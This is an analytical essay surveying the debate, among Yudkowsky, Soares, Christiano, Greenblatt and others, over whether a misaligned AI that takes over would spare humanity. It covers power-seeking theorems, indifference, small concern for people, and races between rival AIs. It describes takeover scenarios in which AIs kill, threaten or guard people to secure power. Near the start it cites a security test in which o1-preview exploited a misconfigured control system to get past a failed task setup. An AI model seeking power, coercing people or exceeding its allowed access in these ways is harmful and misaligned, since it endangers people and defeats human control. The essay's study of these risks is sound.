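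Yudkowsky also doubts that developers would produce easygoing AIs, because training an AI to solve hard problems teaches it to persist. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI asked its model o1-preview to break into a program and find a secret text. The program had failed to start, but the model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy and made that copy print the text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that it produces unlimited wants, because the task had a clear end and OpenAI's account doesn't describe the model seeking anything more once it had the text.

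An agent might care only about one place but still use resources from anywhere. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a page on a site about AI alignment, uses the example of a superintelligence that wants only to keep a single button pressed and could use outside resources to protect it. A large Sun would already provide excellent protection, so Earth's living matter would add very little, but an indifferent agent would still take it if it was worth the effort. The agent would be more likely to leave people alone if the button were so far away that fetching anything from Earth wasn't worth the effort.

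A local goal can also be about Earth. In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant datacenter. To spare Earth, it would have to give up its whole goal, even with billions of other stars available.

Yudkowsky thinks purely local goals are unlikely because a goal about the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. He adds that if training gives an AI a hundred wants, at least one will probably have no such limits, and that one is enough to make the AI want all the sunlight. He doesn't measure how simple such goals are in trained systems. An AI with a hundred unplanned wants might also have one about people, which could be good or bad for them.

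### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume they know what the agent values, but other researchers have asked what an agent with unknown goals would do. They build on instrumental convergence, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped develop. According to this idea, most intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because they are useful for almost any goal.

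Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. This is a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

*POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]*

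*V\** is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. The agent multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for *s* itself, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can let its operators switch it off, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in either of two other states. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent gets an average reward of 1/2 from being switched off and 2/3 from the better of the other two states, so staying on gives it more power.

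Turner and colleagues also give a precise meaning to the claim that "most" goals favor staying on. If any three different rewards are assigned to the three states in every possible order, two thirds of the orders put the highest reward on a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. They apply similar reasoning to Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the rewards can be anything, most sets of rewards favor avoiding immediate capture by a ghost, because a living player can still reach thousands of other states.

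These results are about keeping options open, and cover only agents that act optimally in a finite world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. They say nobody yet understands formally whether, when or why seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower others.

Thorstad objects to counting states in this way. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If a sensible agent would instead see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states. If the agent really would go to Dreamland, developers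 have an easy way to make it harmless. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about real AIs from the theorem alone, though it doesn't affect the proof.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality favors choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and keep more choices available later. He finds no general tendency toward the other goals Bostrom proposed, such as acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of the three tendencies he accepts, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Sharadin (2024) argues that the case for instrumental convergence depends on what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the accounts he examines supports the alarming conclusions.

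An agent's tendency to keep its options open might even help people. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Extinction would be especially hard to reverse. But an agent that wanted only to keep the option of dealing with people could store scans of their brains, which would need very little matter, and let the people die.

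In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes and assumes the agent's goals are random. If one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney admits that real resources fit this description only roughly.

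He also proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected value is 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected value is 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second, so it chooses the second. So which option gives more useful power depends on the agent's goals.

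This limitation matters less for an AI that could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the theory is more informative about such an AI than about one that has to live among many strong rivals. But one agent's power need not reduce that of others. He describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any toppings just by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

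An AI that had already taken over would have nearly absolute power over living people. It would gain more by killing them only if they could interfere with its plans or if it had a use for their resources. The argument about resources depends on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which applies only if the agent cares too little about people to give up those resources.

Thorstad mostly accepts that theorem but finds it unsurprising. He says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He objects that the theorem doesn't show that AIs will regard people as he regards coffee beans. Human designers would choose how much weight an AI gives to the region where people live, and if they gave it a high weight, the AI would move resources there. He also proposes that designers could make an AI give less value to actions that people would probably judge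 catastrophic, or ignore those actions. These proposals would make the AI behave as though it had some concern for people, so even if designers could carry them out reliably, they don't show that an indifferent AI would spare anyone.

Random goals don't make indifference likely either. Suppose an agent assigns each possible outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1, as in one example Tarsney mentions. Two outcomes would almost never get the same value, so the agent would nearly always prefer a future with people to one without them, or the reverse. Strict indifference is more natural for an agent with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, that doesn't depend on most features of the world. So the case for indifference depends on what kinds of goals AIs acquire, which none of these theorems establishes.

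### The cost of attention

In all these models, agents act on every advantage, however small. In practice, finding and pursuing an advantage takes effort, which could either protect people or harm them.

An indifferent agent would spare people if harvesting Earth were not worth the effort. In the two-source example, the harvest of living matter yields 10 units and uses up 4. If planning and supervision used another 7, the agent would leave the living matter alone. The size of the Sun could also help protect people if the agent has a fixed amount of attention, because the richer the Sun is, the more the agent gives up by spending an hour on Earth. But an AI can run more copies of itself, and each copy needs only computers and energy. People would therefore be protected only until the AI had computing power to spare.

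An AI with a small concern for people could also fail to act on it because looking into the matter takes effort. Suppose people's survival makes up a millionth of what an AI values, and the AI never looks into anything that makes up less than a hundred-thousandth. It would let people die even if saving them took almost no resources. Greenblatt doubts that an AI would neglect people in this way. An AI that could run billions of copies of itself would also have little need for such a cutoff, because it could assign one copy to look into saving people.

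A gigawatt of computers running for a year would use about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules, and Earth receives that much sunlight in about a fifth of a second. These figures don't support the more extreme argument that even working out how much sunlight to leave for people would use more computing than the sunlight is worth.

The better version of the argument is that an AI that keeps people alive has to keep predicting what they will do and planning around them, and it loses shortcuts that would work in a world without them. This burden would be heaviest at the start, when the AI has the least computing power. One commenter on Soares's post argues that even several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much energy compared with people's own bodies. Supervision that used as much energy as those bodies would take less than a tenth of the energy humanity now uses. If it used 100 times as much,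 or about 80 trillion watts, it would take several times humanity's present energy use. That would be a serious burden for an AI with a young industry, but it is only about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

Whether people survive an AI's neglect also depends on where the AI is working. If its industry were far from Earth, people might survive because it never got around to harvesting them. But an AI that took over would start on Earth, and if it ignored people while its industry grew there, the waste heat could kill them before it had any reason to harvest them.

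## Whether an advanced AI would have a small concern for humans

For a patient AI, a concern of one billionth for people's survival would outweigh a month's delay by a factor of more than sixty. If people don't threaten such an AI, their fate depends on whether it has a concern of about that size and on exactly what the concern is for.

Christiano and Soares debated this in 2023 in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argued that the wish to see many kinds of beings flourish is itself a human value, which AIs won't automatically come to share. Christiano didn't dispute that. He objected to a stronger idea he found in much of Soares and Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms.

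### The case that a little concern is likely

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help existing weaker agents get what they want, counting only help that takes few resources. He thinks this share is more than one-millionth for people. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to him about 90 percent sure that it would be less than one-trillionth for an AI. He finds it striking that anyone could be so confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we have observed.

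Christiano is asking for very little, since he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that most societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, a billionth is $100,000 a year and a millionth is $100 million.

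Humanity has eight billion members, though, so it takes only one eccentric to provide $100 for almost anything. An AI civilization made up of copies of one system might have much less variety, so a single person may be the fairer comparison. A single person's concern also easily exceeds a trillionth. Someone who takes one second a year to step around a beetle uses about one part in seven million of a 2,000-hour working year, or 140,000 times a trillionth.

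Christiano's main reason to expect the same of AIs is that preferences are messy. People want a great many things, and what they want differs from person to person and from one part of the same mind to another. If an AI's preferences are also made of many loosely related parts, there are many chances for one of them to favor existing people. Suppose there are *N* parts of equal weight, and each has an independent chance *p* of favoring people's survival. The chance that at least one does is

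*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If an AI's concern has a million parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being favorable to humans, the chance that at least one is favorable is about 63 percent. A single favorable part would carry a millionth of the AI's total concern. But if each part's chance were one in a billion, the overall chance would be only 0.1 percent, and nobody knows which figure is closer. The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent. If one feature of the AI's training determined all of them, there would in effect be one chance instead of a million.

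Christiano adds that selection would hardly act against such a small concern. A common rule of thumb is that natural selection can't reliably remove a trait whose disadvantage is smaller than one divided by twice the effective population size. Geneticists often put that size at about 10,000 for early humans, which gives a threshold of one in 20,000. A disposition to give away a billionth of one's resources has a disadvantage far below that threshold.

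The comparison with AI training is looser, because training would test kindness in ordinary tasks, where attention to someone's interests might slow the model down noticeably, and not by asking it to give away a billionth of a galaxy. The counterargument that Christiano found most compelling is that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever and then had little time to remove kindness once they were, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He replies that this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability would eventually stop being kind.

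Selection could also continue after training. If AIs build other AIs, the ones that are best at seizing resources will have the most successors, and a slight concern for people might disappear over many generations. But an AI that cares about the distant future can compete as ruthlessly as its rivals now and act on its concern later. The concern then puts it at little disadvantage, though people benefit only if they survive until the AI acts on it.

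### What one kind species can tell us

Christiano generalizes to AIs from a single example, humans. Critics compare this to shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the hole, because any species could pick one of its own quirks and conclude that intelligent minds generally have it. Christiano accepts this objection to expecting AIs to like art, since people ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would ask whether the AI would kill them, so he thinks the human case counts as evidence on that question.

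It is harder to say how much evidence human kindness provides that an AI would be kind. If you started by treating every possible share of kind minds as equally likely, then after seeing one kind species, you would put the chance that the next mind is kind at two in three. That calculation treats humans and AIs as draws from the same pool, which Soares denies. He summarized Christiano's argument as starting from a chance of about 50 percent, which facts about human history might lower to 10 percent but not to 0.1 percent.

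Yudkowsky has listed about ten causes of human kindness. For example, people needed to trade favors, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favors and kinship, and understood one another through empathy. He thinks the length of the list suggests that kindness is a rare accident. Christiano instead thinks so many separate causes suggest that other minds would have some of their own.

Yudkowsky and Christiano make different assumptions about how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose each of ten causes has a 50 percent chance of being present in a new kind of mind. If kindness needs all ten, one mind in 1,024 will be kind. If any one of them is enough for a trace of kindness, all but one in 1,024 will have that trace. Christiano's assumption seems more natural for a trace, because each item on Yudkowsky's list looks like it could make a mind slightly kinder without the others. Yudkowsky's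 may be closer to the truth for kindness that closely resembles the human sort.

### Why Soares thinks a little is almost as hard as a lot

Soares argues that kindness helped our ancestors have more children by winning them allies and trust. An AI could gain allies and trust in other ways. It could build a record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to inspect, or merge with its allies. Training that rewards cooperation might therefore produce a cooperative AI that has no concern for anyone.

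A mind that adopted other people's goals would still have to settle many details, such as how far to adopt them, how long to be patient, and what counts as cheating. Humans settled these in a way that reflects their own past. Soares also suspects that people imagine other minds with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why the thought of someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might represent people in a completely different format from itself, so that thinking about their pain would not hurt it. He offers this as one example of how a difference in design could matter, and doesn't claim that AIs are certain to lack empathy.

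Soares also worries about what happens when an AI examines its own preferences. Suppose it notices that it is kind only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by dropping it. Soares thinks small differences in how an AI resolves such conflicts could lead to very different results. He compares this to a person who enjoys mocking opponents, has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops after reflecting on it. The comparison supports his claim that reflection is unpredictable, but it gives no reason to expect reflection to remove small concerns, because the person's slight doubt outweighs a strong enjoyment of mockery.

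Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, if the concern has to last as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on what it wants. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting the AI to care about the right thing and keep caring about it. Once developers could do that, choosing how strongly it cared would be comparatively easy.

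The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice, because it may have many different reasons for acting that way. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between giving an AI all human values at a low weight and giving it only some of them. The first AI would eventually attend to people once it had satisfied its stronger preferences, but the second might never do anything that people would welcome. Their extreme example, which they consider implausible, is an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty and so repeats the same "best" day forever.

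Christiano answers that evolution produced some kindness by accident. He has a point, since something can be hard to engineer on purpose and still appear often by accident. But an accident is less likely to produce a specific kind of kindness than kindness in general, so the dispute depends on how specific the kindness has to be.

### Replicas and edited people

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. He doesn't expect this to save anyone, because the AI might satisfy that concern better with something else.

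Suppose an AI wants happy human-like minds to exist and uses a millionth of its resources for this. Keeping a person in a shelter takes 10 kilowatts, and running a simulated mind that the AI likes just as much takes 10 watts. The second figure is invented, since nobody knows what such a mind would need. The power that keeps one person alive could then run 1,000 simulated minds. However great its resources, the AI would always get more of what it wants by using them for simulations, so it could devote thousands of times more to this concern than people need and still let every one of them die.

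Whether an AI would keep people depends on how much more it values the people who exist than the best substitute it could have, compared with the share of its resources that keeping them would take. The size of its concern for human-like things is the wrong number to use in this comparison. The table shows what an AI would do if keeping people took one billionth more of its resources than making the substitute.

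| Value of keeping existing people | Value of the best substitute | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millionth | 0 | Keeps the people |
| 1 millionth | 0.9 millionths | Keeps the people |
| 1 millionth | 0.9999 millionths | Replaces them |
| 1 millionth | 1.2 millionths | Replaces them |

In the second row, the AI finds the substitute nearly as good, but its slight attachment to the originals is enough for it to spare them. In the last two rows, the AI cares about humanity in some sense, but people still die.

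Soares thinks humans would behave like the AI in the last row. If he could satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish for $5, he might do it, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understand friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would teach it to value friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted. The supplement gives the example of conservationists, who might well rewrite nature if they could, removing the mosquitoes that kill children or at least anesthetizing animals that larvae eat alive.

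Habryka, another participant in the discussion, suspects that an AI would measure people against some ideal of its own. He speculates that for an AI that had learned from text, the ideal human might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

Christiano finds this a strange picture of helping. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you normally try something else. He imagines weak aliens wondering whether approaching humans will murder them. One alien warns that the humans' ideas of improvement will be as bad as murder. He thinks the warning would be wrong, because most people would ask the aliens, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them.

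Soares replied that he worried more about help the creatures would accept than help they would refuse. Creatures without very consistent preferences might agree to each of a series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He asked what an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would do about the baby growing up. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that people will flourish under such an AI, but it is a weaker argument that they will die, because the wish not to be killed is one of the easiest to discover.

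### Respect for beings that already exist

An AI could avoid this problem if it respected the beings that already exist instead of wanting more of a certain kind of being. A replica, however happy, is no substitute for a person who doesn't want to die. An AI with this kind of respect would be in the first row of the table.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest account of this kind of value in *Being nicer than Clippy*. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips.) He points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Clippy and the utilitarian disagree only about the best way to arrange matter, and neither arrangement is likely to include living people. Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean a disposition to give other agents' preferences some weight for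 their own sake, and to respect the boundaries within which other people may do as they like.

Carlsmith imagines a human waking up in a peaceful civilization whose members have very little happiness and use all their resources to make paperclips. He accepts that preventing suffering can justify interfering with others, but these beings don't suffer at all. Although the human would much prefer a world with more fun in it, Carlsmith thinks the right thing to do would be to mostly leave the paperclip-makers alone. If most people agree, human values already include something that protects existing beings against replacement by better ones. The essay shows that an AI could coherently have this kind of respect for existing beings, but not that it is likely to, since Carlsmith is describing what people value and doesn't claim that many other kinds of agent would come to value it.

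In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov similarly argues that a superintelligence reshaping the world could still let some things persist and keep their autonomy "by virtue of already existing", even if it could make better things. He has also suggested that the simplest version of this is strict non-intervention, in which the AI sets aside some computing power and lets a society run on it undisturbed. "Leave them alone" is easier to interpret than "give them what they want". But if people lived on a physical Earth, the AI would have to do more than ignore them, because the heat from its industry could kill them.

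Habryka doubts that respect for existing weak agents would survive much reflection. He suspects that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" are confused ideas that a wiser mind would replace. People who once cared about the gods in the sky didn't feel they had become cruel when they stopped believing in them, and an AI might come to think about the preferences of living humans in the same way. He thinks that he himself would, more likely than not, end up giving no special consideration to beings just because they were alive in 2022.

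Greenblatt took this to mean that people, if they thought hard enough, would choose human extinction, and found that implausible. He could imagine agreeing to be replaced by something better, but he would still want to keep alive anyone who objected. Habryka felt this missed his point. Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would foresee the danger and steer its own reflection toward a result it would still recognize as kind. Habryka answered that the result might seem fine to the AI and horrifying to us. He noted that some people reason their way to valuing only pleasure and fully endorse the result, although the process looks horrifying to him.

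To keep existing beings alive, an AI's concern must also be for them as individuals. In a comment under his own post, Nesov allows that a very stingy superintelligence might not even upload people, and might instead restart humanity later, when that was more convenient. It could use genetic data, internet archives and a temporary society of AIs pretending to be human. This would preserve what he calls the future of humanity but kill everyone now living.

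### What an AI might learn from human writing

Some people think this debate should focus on the AIs that companies are likely to build, rather than on all the minds that could exist, as much of it does now. Those AIs will probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), so that it can imitate many kinds of people. They then train it further to be helpful and harmless. A powerful AI developed from such a model might inherit a little human kindness even if the developers mostly failed to align it.

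Nesov argues that most people wouldn't want an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took almost no effort or resources and was completely safe. He thinks that pretraining on human data, or a weakly successful attempt at alignment, might plausibly give AIs a similar attitude toward us. If they were also competent enough to keep their values from drifting, the attitude could last indefinitely.

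Christiano argues that the training process makes AI models more likely to be kind to humans. Yudkowsky expects that training an AI to be kind would produce something that diverges from kindness in new circumstances, much as evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food and they invented ice cream. Yet human kindness did carry over to new circumstances, and Christiano thinks the pressures behind it were weaker than those on AI models. The models imitate people known for kindness, they do better in training when they are kind to people, and everyone who deals with them expects them to appear kind.

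One objection is that a system may imitate kindness without being kind, much as an actor can play a saint. To predict what a kind person would write, it only needs to understand kindness. So the friendly behavior of today's models, including their choices in tests, is weaker evidence about their motives than the same behavior would be in a person. It is still some evidence, because kind motives are one possible cause of friendly behavior.

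Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a model that can imitate anyone could in principle take on a cruel character or a kind one. Similarly, according to a footnote in the supplement, an AI that simply picked up preferences from whatever it read about would care about hell roughly as much as heaven, unless something made it favor the things that people speak of fondly. Developers do try to supply such a bias. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs would pick up preferences this way. They think it may be a human quirk that comes from peer pressure and our tribal past.

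One commenter on Nesov's post asked why AIs that learned from people would do better than people, who have so often failed to protect indigenous peoples and other species. Another replied that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to save humans. How much people actually do is a historical question. But many of the worst human cases involved land or labor that the stronger group badly wanted, whereas in the octopus example, saving the weaker group takes almost nothing.

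The most serious objection is that later training could weaken whatever kindness the model took from human writing, or leave it as a habit that the AI discards once it has other options. A company that wants an AI to run a business or do research will repeatedly reward it for getting results on long tasks. When people expected developers to build advanced AI almost entirely by rewarding results, they had little reason to expect any kindness in it. Pretraining on human text gives them a reason, but that reason is weaker the more of an AI's character comes from rewards.

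### A small aversion

When an AI would lose very little by sparing people, a tiny aversion to them could decide the outcome as easily as a tiny concern. If it loses only a billionth by sparing them, an equally small dislike would double its reasons to be rid of them, and a dislike of one millionth would outweigh a concern half that size. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of human-like kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of other human-like traits, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies or enjoying power over others. The commenter thought that, from a selfish point of view, they might prefer that such an AI killed everyone.

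Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He disputed only the claim that it wouldn't care at all, and predictions about human survival that assume it wouldn't. In his comments on Soares's other post, he listed not liking humans very much among the preferences that could lead an AI to kill people, and he considered such preferences a more likely cause of death than literal indifference.

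Suppose an AI's preferences have a million parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of favoring people's survival and the same chance of opposing it, with equal strength. The AI then has about a 35 percent chance of favoring survival on balance and the same chance of opposing it. In the remaining 31 percent of cases, the parts for and against cancel out or there are none. If both chances are ten times higher, the figures are about 45, 45 and 9 percent. Messier preferences make indifference less likely, but they don't by themselves make goodwill more likely than ill will.

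Christiano's argument needs a reason to think concern is more likely than aversion in order to get from "it will care one way or the other" to "it will probably spare us". The best candidates are training on human writing and training to be helpful. People who write about the death of humanity usually treat it as bad, and no AI company deliberately trains its models to want it. So it seems reasonable to expect concern more often than aversion, though nobody can say how much more often.

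An AI might have a small concern for people's survival and also enjoy controlling them. If neither preference canceled the other, the AI would keep people alive in conditions they hated.

### Where the two sides stand

During the exchange, Soares agreed that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. He also became somewhat more inclined to think that an unaligned AI would keep existing people and change them instead of killing them, and said that, given Christiano's argument, the chance of this was plausibly at least one in a thousand. Another participant came to think that the chance of evolved aliens being kind was somewhat higher than the 5 percent under discussion, but still didn't expect AIs to be kind.

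Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their position little since then. In their supplement, they write that it is probably an illusion to hope a small preference would give people a good future, and that even if a young AI had such a preference, it mostly wouldn't survive the AI's changes to itself. In a 2026 review of the book in *Family Medicine*, Huntington quotes a passage in which they apply similar reasoning to joy and wonder. They think a machine could have both, but only if people carefully built it to, because neither is the most efficient way to get things done. Nesov's post, by contrast, treats human survival without power as a likely outcome, and forum users were still linking to it in arguments about AI risk in February 2026.

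The supplement's own examples show how far the disagreement has shifted from whether people would survive to how they would live. It lists ways an AI might care slightly about "free people getting what they want" and still get it wrong. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them. But in most of the other examples, people still exist. They might live apart from one another with a ration of wishes, or under the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or as uploads ruled by whichever of them first learns to control the simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations, not predictions, and that they don't expect an AI to get even this far. The examples strongly support the claim that a little concern would rarely lead to a wonderful future, but they give much weaker support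 to the claim that it would lead to extinction.

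## When the group is a threat, or sparing it loses a race

A lone, patient AI that already controls everything loses almost nothing by sparing people, so even a tiny concern for them is enough to make it do so. If an AI is still fighting people or racing another AI, sparing people may mean risking a large part of everything it wants, because it can't count on having the Sun's vast resources until it has won.

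### Guarding people or killing them

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence could have a reason to kill people even if it had no use for their atoms. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and while they might be helpless against the first on their own, the second might be a serious rival to it. The first AI could secure all its infrastructure against any future rival, or watch people closely enough to stop them from building one, even as they tried to evade the monitoring. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than either.

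He may be right, but an AI with some concern for people won't necessarily choose the easiest option. It will guard them if it cares enough to accept the extra burden. Shulman replied to Soares that guards would use little energy, even with several for each person. The AI would already have secure robots doing other work, so it would only need more copies of them. The guards could also look after people and run their local machinery.

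How large a burden this is depends on how much power the AI controls. If the guards used as much power as people's bodies do, they would need about 800 gigawatts in total. That is 4 to 8 percent of the power humanity uses now, which is between 10,000 and 20,000 gigawatts, depending on how you count.

| Power the AI controls | Share the guards would use |
|---|---|
| 2 trillion watts | 40 percent |
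| 20 trillion watts | 4 percent |
| 20,000 trillion watts | 0.004 percent |
| The Sun's whole output | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Shulman's reply is therefore convincing if the AI has already won, but much less so if it is barely ahead. A weaker AI might not have to guard everyone, though. Building a superintelligence takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so the AI could guard the chip factories and data centers and mostly ignore everyone else. It would still face risks from hidden hardware and from people trying to retake those sites.

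For both kinds of AI, the remaining risk probably matters more than the energy the guards use. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. At that level of risk, an AI with a concern of one millionth would have no reason to kill anyone out of fear.

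An AI that is barely ahead faces much larger risks, including the risk that an attempt to kill people will fail. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of losing everything if it leaves people alive and a 1 percent chance if it tries to kill them. It would spare them only if its concern for them were more than one hundredth, 10,000 times the concern of one millionth. But if trying to kill people would unite them against it and raise its chance of losing to 3 percent, even an AI with no concern for them would leave them alone for now.

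People would be most dangerous to the AI early on, when it would also have the least energy for guarding them. Once its probes were on their way to other galaxies, a rival built on Earth could no longer take everything from it. If the AI got through the early period without killing people, it would have little reason to start killing them out of fear later.

### Two rivals and a month's delay

Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI that expands a few days sooner than the others may get a much larger share of the total, even though all the AIs together would gain almost nothing in the long run by expanding a few days sooner.

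Suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding and will eventually divide everything they can reach in proportion to their industry. One of them falls behind because it keeps Earth livable. If it loses enough time for its rival's industry to double *n* times, its share is

*1 ÷ (1 + 2ⁿ)*

The table shows what it loses by waiting a month.

| Time for industry to double | Doublings lost | Final share of the AI that waits | Part of its original half that it gives up |
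|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1/12 | 48.6 percent | 2.9 percent |
| One month | 1 | 33.3 percent | 33 percent |
| One week | 4.3 | 4.7 percent | 91 percent |

By waiting a month, a lone, patient agent loses only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could reach. The AI in a race loses nearly two billion times as large a share from the same delay, even if industry doubles only once a year. With a concern of one millionth for people, it would accept falling behind by about 90 seconds to spare them, or about eight seconds if industry doubled every month.

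Fast growth helps people if there is only one AI, because it shortens the delay that sparing them causes. It doesn't help them in a race, where the AI's loss depends on how many doublings it falls behind, not on how long each one takes. In the earlier example, keeping Earth livable meant starting in space with a thirtieth of the industry the AI could otherwise have had. Against a rival that ignored the limit, its share would fall from 50 percent to about 3 percent, whether industry doubled every day or every year.

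The example assumes that the AIs divide resources in proportion to their industry. In a war, a small lead might decide which one got everything, so waiting could be even worse. If they had already agreed on fixed shares, neither would lose anything from its share by waiting.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. In his reply to Christiano, he suggests that they disagree because they differ on how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI could win quickly, people would only have to survive a short race before they were dealing with a lone agent again. But slowing down for people would make an AI less likely to win, so the winner might well be an AI that hadn't slowed down.

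### When rivals could agree to wait

If both AIs wait a month, each still gets half, and each loses only what a lone agent would. Two AIs with even a slight concern for people should therefore want to agree to wait. But if one breaks the agreement and expands a month early, its share rises to 51.4 percent with yearly doubling or 66.7 percent with monthly doubling. The AI that waited would then lose part of its share, probably without saving anyone, because waste heat from the other AI's industry alone could make Earth unlivable.

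In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes a similar point about AIs that don't want fast industrial growth. If other AIs do want it, it will happen anyway unless the AIs coordinate or those opposed fight the rest. He thinks a tiny concern for people would be enough for an AI to spare them, except when AIs that can't coordinate are in an industrial race and an AI would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by keeping people alive.

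An agreement would work only if each AI could catch the other cheating before it gained much, and the faster industry grows, the sooner inspectors would have to notice. A cheater that went unnoticed for a week would have about 1 percent more industry than its rival if industry doubled every year, but 17 percent more if it doubled every month.

AIs might be better than people at making such agreements if, as Soares suggests, they could inspect one another's thinking or merge. They could also share the work of sparing people, for example if one built and ran the shelters and the other gave it some machines in return. Only one of them would have to care about people, because an indifferent AI would agree to wait if it received slightly more than the tiny amount it lost by waiting.

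An agreement would be harder to keep with more AIs, since a single cheater could ruin it. If each of ten AIs independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten did would be only about 35 percent. Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one cares about people, but that helps only if that AI can persuade or force the rest to wait.

### Deaths during the takeover

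People might also die before any AI has won. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost no one to most people. Killing many people might make it easier for an AI to win, or an AI might win only partly and kill people to hold its position. Failed attempts could also kill many, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death.

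A weaker AI has more reason to kill. Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of taking over without mass killing and a 91 percent chance with it. It would hold back only if sparing people was worth about one hundredth of everything it values. If it already had a 99.9999 percent chance of taking over, killing people could raise that chance by at most one in a million. Christiano adds that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

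But a weaker AI also depends more on people. Until it has enough robots, it needs people to run the power stations, repair its computers and make new chips. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. Under the rule, the allies' help counts as a benefit to the AI, and it may be a much stronger reason to spare them than any concern the AI has for them. That protects them only until the AI can replace them, and it may do little for people the AI doesn't need.

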